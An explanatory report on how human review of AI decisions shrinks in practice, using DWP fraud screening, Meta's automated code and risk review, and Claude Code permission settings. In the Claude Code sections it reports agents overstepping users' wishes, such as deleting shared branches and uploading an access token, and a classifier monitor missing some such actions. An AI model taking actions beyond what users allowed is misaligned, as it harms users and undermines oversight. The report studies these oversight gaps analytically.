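# Human review of AI decisions that shrinks in practice while the documents still claim full coverage

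## What does it mean to say that a person reviews an AI system's decisions?

Human review means that a person examines a system's decision before it takes effect and has the power to change it. Many organisations let software make or propose decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan or invite someone to an interview, and many of them promise that a person reviews these decisions. They usually make this promise when managers first approve the system. Staff may later exempt some kinds of decision to save time, and the remaining reviews may become a formality, while the governance documents still describe the arrangement that the managers approved.

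Organisations promise human review for several reasons, the most obvious being to correct errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list the hopes behind it, including that people judge unusual cases better than software and consider ethical and social norms. Another reason is accountability, or wanting a person to answer for the outcome, although Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a reviewer's approval does not relieve the organisation of any responsibility. Some organisations have a legal duty, for example under the EU's AI Act. Promising review also reassures the public, a use that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to in *Humanwashing*. Their title, modelled on "greenwashing", means talking about human involvement to make a system look good without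 disclosing what the human does.

### One decision, step by step

People who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of people the model profiles at around one million a year.

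DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes how requests for advances are checked for fraud. The model uses data from the claim to calculate the probability that the request is fraudulent. A routing rule, the software setting that determines which decisions go to a person, then flags requests that score above a threshold, according to the legal magazine Counsel. Flagged requests go to a DWP employee, who looks at the available information and either pays or declines. The same employee also receives a control group of other requests, sees no risk score, and does not know that a model sent the case. Requests that no fraud control picks out go through automatically. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again.

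People can therefore intervene at several points, though only the caseworker's step is human review in the strict sense. Someone sets the threshold before any request arrives. The caseworker acts between the score and the payment. A supervisor could watch the stream of automatic payments and halt it if something looked wrong, though DWP's record describes no such role. An appeal comes after a refusal has taken effect. Analysts also look at totals. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, compares how often the model flags different groups with how often those flags prove right. For some age groups the two did not match, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

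DWP describes the arrangement in broader terms. In its fairness assessment, it says the ultimate safeguard is that "there is always a human intervention and decision", and in its public record it says "All payment decisions are made by a human". *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, in Civil Service World, quotes a spokesperson as saying "Real people always make the final call". Yet both DWP documents compare waiting times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if "decision" means a decision on a flagged request, or a refusal, which the model cannot issue by itself. Outsiders cannot work out how many payments are made without an employee examining them, because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use under an exemption in freedom of information law.

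This is evidence only of loose wording. DWP discloses that it approves some cases automatically and that it used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Nothing in either document suggests that DWP caseworkers have stopped judging the cases they get.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe where the person stands relative to a "loop". Darapaneni and colleagues define a person in the loop as one who approves each decision, a person on the loop as one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop as one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Approving every decision gives the tightest control, but it is slow, and when the volume is high it turns into rubber-stamping, where the person approves what the system proposes without forming their own judgement. Monitoring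 takes less of the person's time, but it depends on them staying alert, and alertness fades. Reviewing aggregate results works at any volume, but the person finds harm to individuals late.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is what happens if the person does nothing. When the person is in the loop, no decision is issued without them. When the person is on the loop, the process runs by itself, though they can redirect it. The paper illustrates the difference with two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Silence therefore blocks the action at the first level and allows it at the second. If a person who must approve each decision falls behind, cases pile up and somebody complains, but if a person with only a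 veto falls behind, the decisions go out on time and nobody notices.

The timing of a review matters only because it affects what the reviewer can still change. A reviewer can stop any decision that the organisation holds until it has been checked, even if it is held for a week, but someone who reads the log the morning after payment can only change how the system behaves from then on. Baum and Laux treat this delayed reading as a form of being on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does the same, and predicts that the practice will spread because it lets oversight cover more activity. Under the definitions of Darapaneni and colleagues, much of it would count as over the loop. Because the labels are unsettled, it is safer to ask what the person can still prevent.

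Asking whether a whole system has a human in the loop also makes little sense, because the human's role can differ from one decision to the next. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, in the DWP model, a person is in the loop for every refusal that follows from a flag, nobody is in the loop for an automatic payment, and analysts are over the loop once a year. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor. They point out that keeping a coworker "in the loop" means informing them without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop exists so that somebody or something acts.

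Organisations often intend to move from one form of review to another. In interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described approval by a person as the current default, and many expected monitoring to replace it. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with humans in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

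### What a reviewer needs

A person who must approve an AI system's decisions may still be unable to review them. Sterz and colleagues propose that oversight works only if the person can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions, and has intentions that fit the role. In an office, meeting these conditions depends largely on information, time, competence and authority.

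In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between having the relevant signs of error available, noticing them, and interpreting them correctly. More information can make a review worse, because a reviewer who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that agree with it. DWP guards against this by hiding the score, but this also keeps the caseworker from knowing why they received the case.

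Simple arithmetic shows how much time a reviewer has for each decision. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer of loan accounts who handles about 300 proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that is 96 seconds for each, including any decision to freeze a customer's account. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their formal definition, but they doubt that anyone without it could be effective.

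A reviewer has authority when an override, which means changing or rejecting what the system proposed, alters the result and puts no burden on the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. Paperwork can have a similar but milder effect, since a reviewer who has to write a report for an override may let a bad decision stand.

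Poland's employment service lacked most of the things on this list. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and its advisers had formal power to override the result. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

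### Measuring how much review there is

Four quantities keep the promise and the practice apart. Stated coverage is the share of decisions that the organisation's documents say a person reviews. Actual coverage is the number of decisions a person reviewed, divided by all the decisions the system made in the same period. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Effective coverage is the share of all wrong decisions, reviewed or not, that human review stops. The last of these is a product:

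effective coverage = (wrong decisions that reach a reviewer ÷ all wrong decisions) × catch rate

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 200 of them are wrong. Human reviewers look at every decision, so a claim of 100% review is true. But the reviewers are hurried and stop only 30 of the 200 errors. The catch rate and effective coverage are both 15%, and the other 170 wrong decisions take effect with a reviewer's approval. The table adds three versions in which the organisation exempts 60% of decisions from human review.

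| Arrangement | Actual coverage | Errors reaching a reviewer | Catch rate | Errors stopped | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of everything | 100% | 200 | 15% | 30 | 15% |
| 60% exempt, chosen at random | 40% | 80 | 15% | 12 | 6% |
| 60% exempt, most errors still sent to review | 40% | 180 | 15% | 27 | 13.5% |
| Same routing, more time for each case | 40% | 180 | 50% | 90 | 45% |

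The bottom row shows the case for exempting some decisions from review. Reviewing fewer decisions, chosen better and checked more carefully, stops three times as many errors as hurried review of everything. Somebody has to check that the routing rule really finds the errors and that the time saved is spent on the remaining cases instead of being used to cut staff, because the result depends on both.

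The first factor in the formula equals actual coverage only when errors fall evenly across reviewed and unreviewed decisions. A good routing rule raises coverage above that by sending reviewers a larger share of the errors. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. The share of requests the model flags is secret, but suppose it is a tenth. If the control group resembles requests in general, the flagged tenth would contain about three tenths of the fraud that caseworkers can recognise. The other seven tenths would be paid unless some other control caught it.

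The catch rate has a trap in it too, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to the checking of AI-assisted work. It pairs the hit rate H (the catch rate under another name) with the false-alarm rate FA, the share of sound items that the checker wrongly changes. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

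d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who stops 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.1. One who stops 80% of both has a d′ of zero and might as well roll dice.

The same theory gives the best threshold for rejecting a decision, which rises as errors become rarer. If 2% of decisions are wrong, sound decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. If a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, a reviewer should then override only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a sound one. The threshold is lower when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. A careful reviewer of a fairly accurate system may therefore approve nearly everything, which looks much like rubber-stamping to an outside observer.

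### Two different failures

Effective coverage can fall because wrong decisions no longer reach a person, or because the person who receives them does not judge them. Decisions stop reaching a person because of an exemption, which may be a rule, a setting or only a habit. An investigator can look for exemptions in routing rules and in counts of reviewed cases.

A reviewer's failure to judge leaves less of a trace, because a missed error looks the same in the log as a correct approval. To find out what share of errors reviewers catch, someone has to re-examine approved cases or place deliberately wrong decisions, called seeded errors, in the queue. One cause of the failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Another is "approval fatigue", discussed by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*,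 in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Baum and Laux observe that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but provides no oversight.

The two losses compound. If half the errors bypass review and reviewers catch half of the rest, review stops a quarter of all errors. Fixing one loss can also worsen the other. An organisation that discovers a large exemption may send every case back to the same few reviewers. Its claim of 100% coverage is then accurate, but each reviewer has far less time per case, and the organisation may have moved from the bottom row of the table to the top one.

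## By what routes do decisions stop reaching a human reviewer?

Decisions usually stop reaching a human reviewer because someone changes a setting, a definition or a habit, and rarely because the organisation abolishes review outright. Such changes can happen in at least nine ways, and one system can combine several.

When an engineer at Meta changes the company's software, a colleague normally reads the change before it goes live. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), the company's engineers describe a system called RADAR that approves some changes without waiting for a human reader. RADAR has examined about 535,000 changes and released about 332,000 of them. These decisions concern code, but a bank or a benefits office could use most of the same settings.

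### Thresholds, safe categories and favourable decisions

The simplest way to exempt decisions from review is to set a threshold. An insurer might automatically pay every claim under £500, or every claim to which its model gives a confidence score of at least 95%, and send the rest to a person. Anyone who raises the money limit or lowers the confidence limit exempts more claims, usually by editing one number. The exempt share can also grow while the limits stay the same. If the insurer installs a new model that gives more claims a score of at least 95%, more claims skip review, even if the new model is no more accurate.

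RADAR applies a percentile threshold to a risk score, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a failure in live software. At the 25th percentile, only the safest quarter of changes can skip human review, provided they pass the other checks; at the 50th, the safest half can. Meta moved the threshold from the 25th to the 50th, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Changes that people write have a stricter default, the 5th percentile, and automated sources without a special allowance face the 20th. One part of the company has loosened the threshold for automated changes so far that the score hardly restricts them. The share of changes that humans review can therefore differ widely between two teams at Meta, even when the same description of the process applies to both.

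Adams and colleagues found no sign that the looser threshold did harm. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because RADAR picks out low-risk changes, which would probably cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a causal estimate. The rates also cover all RADAR-reviewed changes, so they don't show how often the changes exempted by the looser threshold, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, were undone or caused incidents.

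A "low-risk" category can exempt decisions from human review, just as a numerical threshold can. RADAR's safe changes include deleting unused code, adding tests and updating documentation. Such a category can expand to cover more kinds of changes while keeping the same name. The model that reads the code for RADAR may also approve changes to how the software behaves, if it judges them correct and low-risk enough. For some routine edits, a person at Meta reviews the script that makes them once, and Meta then accepts everything the script produces without anyone reviewing the individual edits.

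An organisation can also exempt from human review only the decisions that favour the person concerned. DWP, for example, pays unflagged advances automatically. Similarly, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that Meta was using AI models to screen out some posts that it was "highly confident" did not break its rules, which left reviewers more time for the others. DWP's version is attractive because no claimant loses money without a person's involvement. But a wrong approval is still an error, and the person who benefits from it will not appeal. Those who bear the loss, such as the taxpayers who fund a fraudulent claim, may never learn that a decision took place.

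### Review that comes late, in part or on request

Some exemptions begin as temporary relief from a backlog. Suppose a licensing office has 6,000 renewals waiting and suspends human review of renewals for three months. By the time the queue clears, the office has moved its reviewers to other work, and restoring review would create a new queue, so the suspension continues. An outsider would need the original end date and proof that the office ignored it to document such a case fully, and organisations have little reason to publish either.

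Meta's risk score is a milder case of this kind. Engineers first developed it so that low-risk changes could still go out during code freezes, when the company holds most changes back. It is now used in about 20 features, and RADAR uses it all year. Meta built RADAR because some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review, but Adams and colleagues describe it as something to expand gradually, not as a stopgap.

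Organisations can also cut the work by reviewing only a sample. Suppose the hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a month, 200 of them wrong. If reviewers check a random 5%, they see 500 decisions and about 10 errors. Even if they catch all 10 before the decisions take effect, the other 190 wrong decisions still take effect. If they read the sample afterwards, as auditors usually do, all 200 take effect. With 10 errors in 500 decisions, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. This estimate helps managers decide whether to keep using the system, but it doesn't help the people affected by errors outside the sample.

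RADAR postpones some reviews and waives others. An engineer can release a change at once if it passes a first set of checks, and a colleague reads it later. If the change also passes a stricter set, nobody has to read it. The engineer can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

That last option is an example of review on request, which keeps the reviewers but makes someone else responsible for calling them in. It works only if the person who can ask suspects a problem and is willing to accept the delay. An organisation can also let a decision go ahead unless a reviewer objects. RADAR releases approved automated changes after a set delay, during which a person can reject them. In Baum and Laux's terms, that reviewer is "on the loop" and no longer "in the loop".

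### A new reviewer, a new name or a new kind of decision

An organisation can keep the review step but give it to a second AI. In RADAR, a language model reads most changes and sorts what it finds into safe and risky. Some of the changes come from RACER, another AI system at Meta, so one AI writes the code and another approves it. Before a type of RACER task qualifies, Meta requires a clean 60-day record, including a low rate of rejection by human reviewers. Once people stop reading those changes, they have few chances to reject one, so the rejection rate becomes a poor guide to quality.

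Changes are still called "reviewed" when software replaces the human reviewer, so a reader of the statistics may not notice the switch. Software examined the 535,000 changes that Adams and colleagues call "RADAR-reviewed". Meta is making a similar switch in moderating what users post. By June 2026, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which cites the news site Axios. The company aims to exceed 90% for specific formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) describes the method as rerouting requests for human review to language models.

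Meta employees complained to the Guardian in November that the company's AI systems misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a good average can hide poor results in particular languages.

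Renaming a decision can take it outside the review rule without any change to the software. An employer might promise human review of every hiring decision, then use software that ranks 1,000 applicants and "recommends" 50, with a recruiter reading only those 50 applications. If the employer calls the ranking "triage", it can still say that a person makes every hiring decision, even though the software alone decided the outcome for the other 950 applicants. DWP's statement that people make "all payment decisions" depends on a similarly narrow meaning of "decision".

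Actual coverage can also fall without anyone exempting a decision from review. Suppose a council uses software to decide 1,000 parking appeals a month, and a person reviews each one. The council then starts using the software for 3,000 permit applications a month, which the review rule doesn't cover. Actual coverage falls from 100% to 25%, although the reviewers do the same work as before. Sometimes staff start using the technology before any review rule exists. In an interview for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a manager at a national government ministry reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies.

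### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta also reviews new products and features for risks to users, separately from code review and content moderation. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread false content. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews, and an update could not go out to billions of users until they approved it. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond, reporters for the American broadcaster NPR, that privacy reviews had been required since Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

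In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases it then receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies risks and lists requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements and can then launch. People may still review a project that involves new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it. An employee said the rollout had been speeding up through April and May.

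The plan therefore combines review on request with a category of routine cases, and it has the people who want to launch confirm compliance themselves. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought automation could cut duplicated effort, as long as people kept a check on it.

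Meta said publicly that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Internal documents showed the company considering automation in areas that few people would call low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The two can be consistent, because even a sensitive area includes trivial changes, such as moving a button in an app for teenagers, which is probably harmless. But then "low-risk" describes individual projects, not whole areas, and the reassurance depends on how the system sorts those projects using the product team's answers.

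Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the NPR report in a conversation that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, hosted and wrote up. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman said, adding that humans were still in control of the process. But Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the "instant decision". The new process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, including two of the sensitive areas NPR had named. It would probably extend later to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright.

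Sherman argued that people write the rules in advance and software applies them. In one example, a new product would go through a set of data-deletion rules before a final human review. However, according to IAPP, people also assess the issues that the automated review flags or does not cover, which implies that other projects go ahead without human assessment. A project handled this way gets no human review, because nobody examines the particular decision, even though people control the process in the sense that they wrote its rules.

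Meta kept some safeguards. It told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. An internal announcement said the company's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to oversee decisions on products and user data in the European Union, so a feature might receive more human attention there than elsewhere.

In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI reviews low-risk updates, which people audit later, while people still review high-risk or novel ones. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for Meta's products, told staff in a memo that a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that the published parts of the memo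 mention automation but not AI, so some of the change may come from ordinary software. It adds that the affected teams appeared to be responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which requires independent privacy audits until 2039. Whether the new process uses AI or ordinary software, the job cuts would make it harder for Meta to return to full human review.

By March 2026, Meta was presenting the change as an achievement. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) writes that the goal is a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". According to Protti, AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems, and AI strengthens human judgement rather than replacing it. The article doesn't specify whether experts double-check every case or only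 some, so actual coverage could be near 100% or near the 10% that the 2025 plan implied.

Meta's public account of its privacy programme doesn't show how many reviews people carry out. In its *Privacy progress update*, which was online in August 2026, the company says it reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. That figure could still be accurate if people examined only a tenth of them, or about 180. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, a lawyer for Meta argued in November 2026 that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the company's settlement with the agency.

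There is good evidence that Meta deliberately made human review the exception, but much less evidence of how far this change has gone. The 90% figure comes from a plan, and neither Protti's article nor the programme page gives the share of projects that a person now assesses.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

At Meta, managers decided to change the default, but individual users can produce a similar result on their own. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

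Users who tire of the prompts can write an allow-rule, which permits every command that fits a pattern. A narrow rule might let the agent run one particular test without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, as of June 2026. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes a folder or uploads a private file, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. That leaves about 1.5% of users with only narrower rules.

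The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Allow-rules are only one way to avoid prompts. About 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

These percentages count users and sessions rather than commands, so they do not measure actual coverage. Someone with a Python rule may still see prompts for other kinds of command, while a heavy user with a broad rule may run thousands of commands without review. The figures do not show how much protection users gave up either, since testers in Anthropic's 1,053-person experiment stopped few of the dangerous commands they saw. The growth rate may also be out of date, because Anthropic made automatic checks the default for many users in August 2026, and those checks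 set aside the broadest allow-rules.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced Claude Code users more often ran the agent with full auto-approval, approving nothing by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from start to stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

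Anthropic interprets the combination as a change of strategy, in which newcomers approve each action and experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. The rise in interruptions suggests that people have not simply stopped watching. But many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

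Experience may not be the cause of the change, either. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to auto-approve from the start. Anthropic suggests that some of the shift came from users changing a cautious default to suit preferences they already had.

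People also seem to be less involved in harder work. The same study examined agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The percentages are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not see any review that customers did elsewhere.

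The Claude Code figures all describe choices by individual users, so they do not show an institution breaking a promise. A programmer working alone has made no such promise. But if an employer's security policy says that developers approve every command, one developer can make that policy inaccurate by adding a line to a settings file, without a meeting or a change to the policy. Employers sometimes notice. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted automatic checks because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

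## Why does each exemption look reasonable when it is made?

People who propose an exemption usually have a good argument. They may point out that reviewers almost never change the AI's decision in these cases, that little is at stake, or that someone can undo a mistake later. Or they may say that the queue is too long and that reviewers' attention would do more good elsewhere. Each of these arguments is sometimes right, but they depend on facts that the person approving the exemption often doesn't have, such as how many errors the reviewers miss.

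### When reviewers never change anything

Suppose a bank's system proposes changes to customers' records, and reviewers have approved the last 500 address changes without an override. A manager suggests exempting address changes from review. If a share p of the proposals is wrong and reviewers catch every error, the chance of seeing no overrides in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 500 cases, that chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 0.6%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same bound.

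This calculation assumes perfect reviewers. If their catch rate is d, only a share p × d of cases leads to an override, and the bound becomes:

upper bound on the error rate = 3 ÷ (n × d)

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 500 cases without an override | Wrong decisions per 10,000 at that bound | Clean cases needed for a bound of 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 60 | 500 |
| 50% | 1.2% | 120 | 1,000 |
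| 13.6% | 4.4% | 440 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 12% | 1,200 | 10,000 |

One experiment measured the 13.6% catch rate, and the other rates are for comparison. If reviewers approve everything without looking, the catch rate d is zero, and even a million approvals are no evidence about errors.

A low override rate fits both an accurate system and inattentive reviewers. If 0.1% of the AI's proposals at one bank are wrong and reviewers catch every error, the bank has about a 61% chance of seeing no overrides in 500 cases. If 2% are wrong at another bank and reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors, the chance is about 26%. The second bank has 20 times the error rate, yet a record with no overrides favours an accurate system over inattentive reviewers by little more than two to one.

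When reviewers pay less attention, they override fewer errors, and this can look like evidence that review is unnecessary. Suppose 10 of every 500 proposals are wrong, and reviewers with enough time override five of them. Then their workload doubles, they hurry, and they override only one in every 10 wrong proposals. The system is no better than before, but a manager who looks only at the override rate sees it fall by 80% and may conclude that the system no longer needs review.

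Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate isn't alarming in itself, but it also doesn't show how many harmful commands users would stop.

Managers may also choose which category to exempt after seeing the results. If a bank has 20 categories and reviewers override 0.5% of cases in each, any one category has about an 8% chance of going 500 cases without an override, so one or two of the 20 will probably have no overrides by chance. The cases can also change after the exemption. The 500 address changes arrived while somebody was checking them, and a fraudster who learns that nobody checks them any more has a reason to submit fraudulent ones.

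The argument is sound if tests, such as seeding errors into the cases, have shown that reviewers catch a high share of the AI's mistakes, and if future cases will resemble past ones. Without such tests, "no overrides in 500 cases" is mostly evidence of how often reviewers intervene, rather than how often the AI is wrong.

### Low stakes and reversible errors

Review can cost more than it saves. If a check costs £2, 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch half of those, and each error costs £50, the average check prevents 25 pence of harm. Few people would defend spending £2 to do that.

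The weak point is the £50, which someone has to estimate in advance, usually by looking at the decision on its own. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the stakes depend on where an output goes next. They write about police use of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can attempt almost any task described in words. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor reads it to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection. Automatic sorting of incoming reports also looks routine, but the stakes are higher if it keeps giving low priority to a kind of crime that mostly affects one group.

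A faulty rule in software can also repeat the same error for everyone it applies to, whereas a clerk who misreads one form harms one person. Relins and Birks add that many small uses may together change what an organisation knows and how it decides, in ways that auditors would struggle to trace. They suggest treating all policing as high-stakes, which would avoid arguments about where to draw the line but wouldn't help a police force with few reviewers choose what to check first. Following a sample of "low-stakes" outputs to see what people later did with them would be more useful.

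Claude Code's auto mode is a good example of the argument from reversibility. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because developers can inspect the edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. The person who would notice a bad edit is also working on the same project.

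Other mistakes are harder to undo. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went beyond what users wanted. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project, from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The engineer can cancel the token, but only after learning about the upload, and cancelling it doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it.

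"We can reverse it" often means only that the software has a button for doing so. Reversing an error helps only if somebody notices it in time. A benefits office can pay a wrongly refused claimant six weeks late, but the payment won't cancel an eviction or the interest on a loan. Before exempting a category because its errors are reversible, a manager could ask how many known errors staff reversed last year and how long it took.

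### Long queues and scarce attention

If 1,000 decisions arrive each day and reviewers can handle 900, the queue grows by 100 a day. After 30 working days, 3,000 people are waiting. Delay itself harms people, particularly those who need money quickly, so people who say something must be done about the queue are often right.

AI makes this problem more common because it can produce decisions faster than an organisation can hire reviewers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they associate with groups of interacting AI agents. Hiring a few more reviewers would not help much in that situation.

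Relins and Birks think the conflict is built into some uses of AI. When a model writes an analysis, a reviewer can often verify it only by doing the analysis again, which takes the time the model was supposed to save. An organisation then has to give up some of the time saved or some of the checking. Their argument is convincing for long summaries and assessments, but it applies less to outputs that are quick to check, such as whether an address matches the one on a customer's letter.

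A long queue shows that reviewers have too much work, but not which decisions are safe to release without review. Exempting the largest category shortens the queue fastest, but that category may not be the safest. Overload also makes a low override rate weaker evidence of safety, because hurried reviewers catch fewer errors and so override fewer decisions. An organisation could instead hire more reviewers, limit how many cases the system handles, or accept the wait for some kinds of decision.

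The strongest of the usual arguments is that reviewers should focus on the decisions where review does the most good. As the arithmetic on effective coverage showed, reviewing 40% of decisions carefully can stop more errors than hurrying through all of them. A manager can check whether the saved time goes to the remaining cases by comparing the minutes reviewers spend on each one before and after the exemption. If that time hasn't increased, the exemption has only reduced the amount of review.

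Whether an automatic check seems like an improvement depends on what it is compared with, as Anthropic's auto mode shows. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says this is a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved each action carefully. An organisation can make the same choice of comparison without noticing. If its policy requires careful approval but its staff have been skipping the prompts, a new automatic check improves on current practice while still falling short of the policy.

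### How sound steps make an unsound total

Managers normally compare a proposed exemption with the current arrangement, and the difference may be a few more errors and much less work. Suppose a company allows any change that raises the number of uncaught errors by no more than 5%. A manager who makes one change each month, each raising uncaught errors by 5%, will have raised them by about 80% after a year without breaking the rule. To see this, someone would have to compare the latest arrangement with the original design, and no single proposal requires that comparison.

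Different managers also approve different exemptions. The head of claims at an insurer might stop reviewing small claims because the audit team samples them every month. The head of audit, told that reviewers see every unusual claim, might halve the sample. Each has relied on a check that the other has weakened. Both may have acted within their authority. The insurer may also have no form for reporting the total share of decisions that go through without review, so nobody is responsible for that number.

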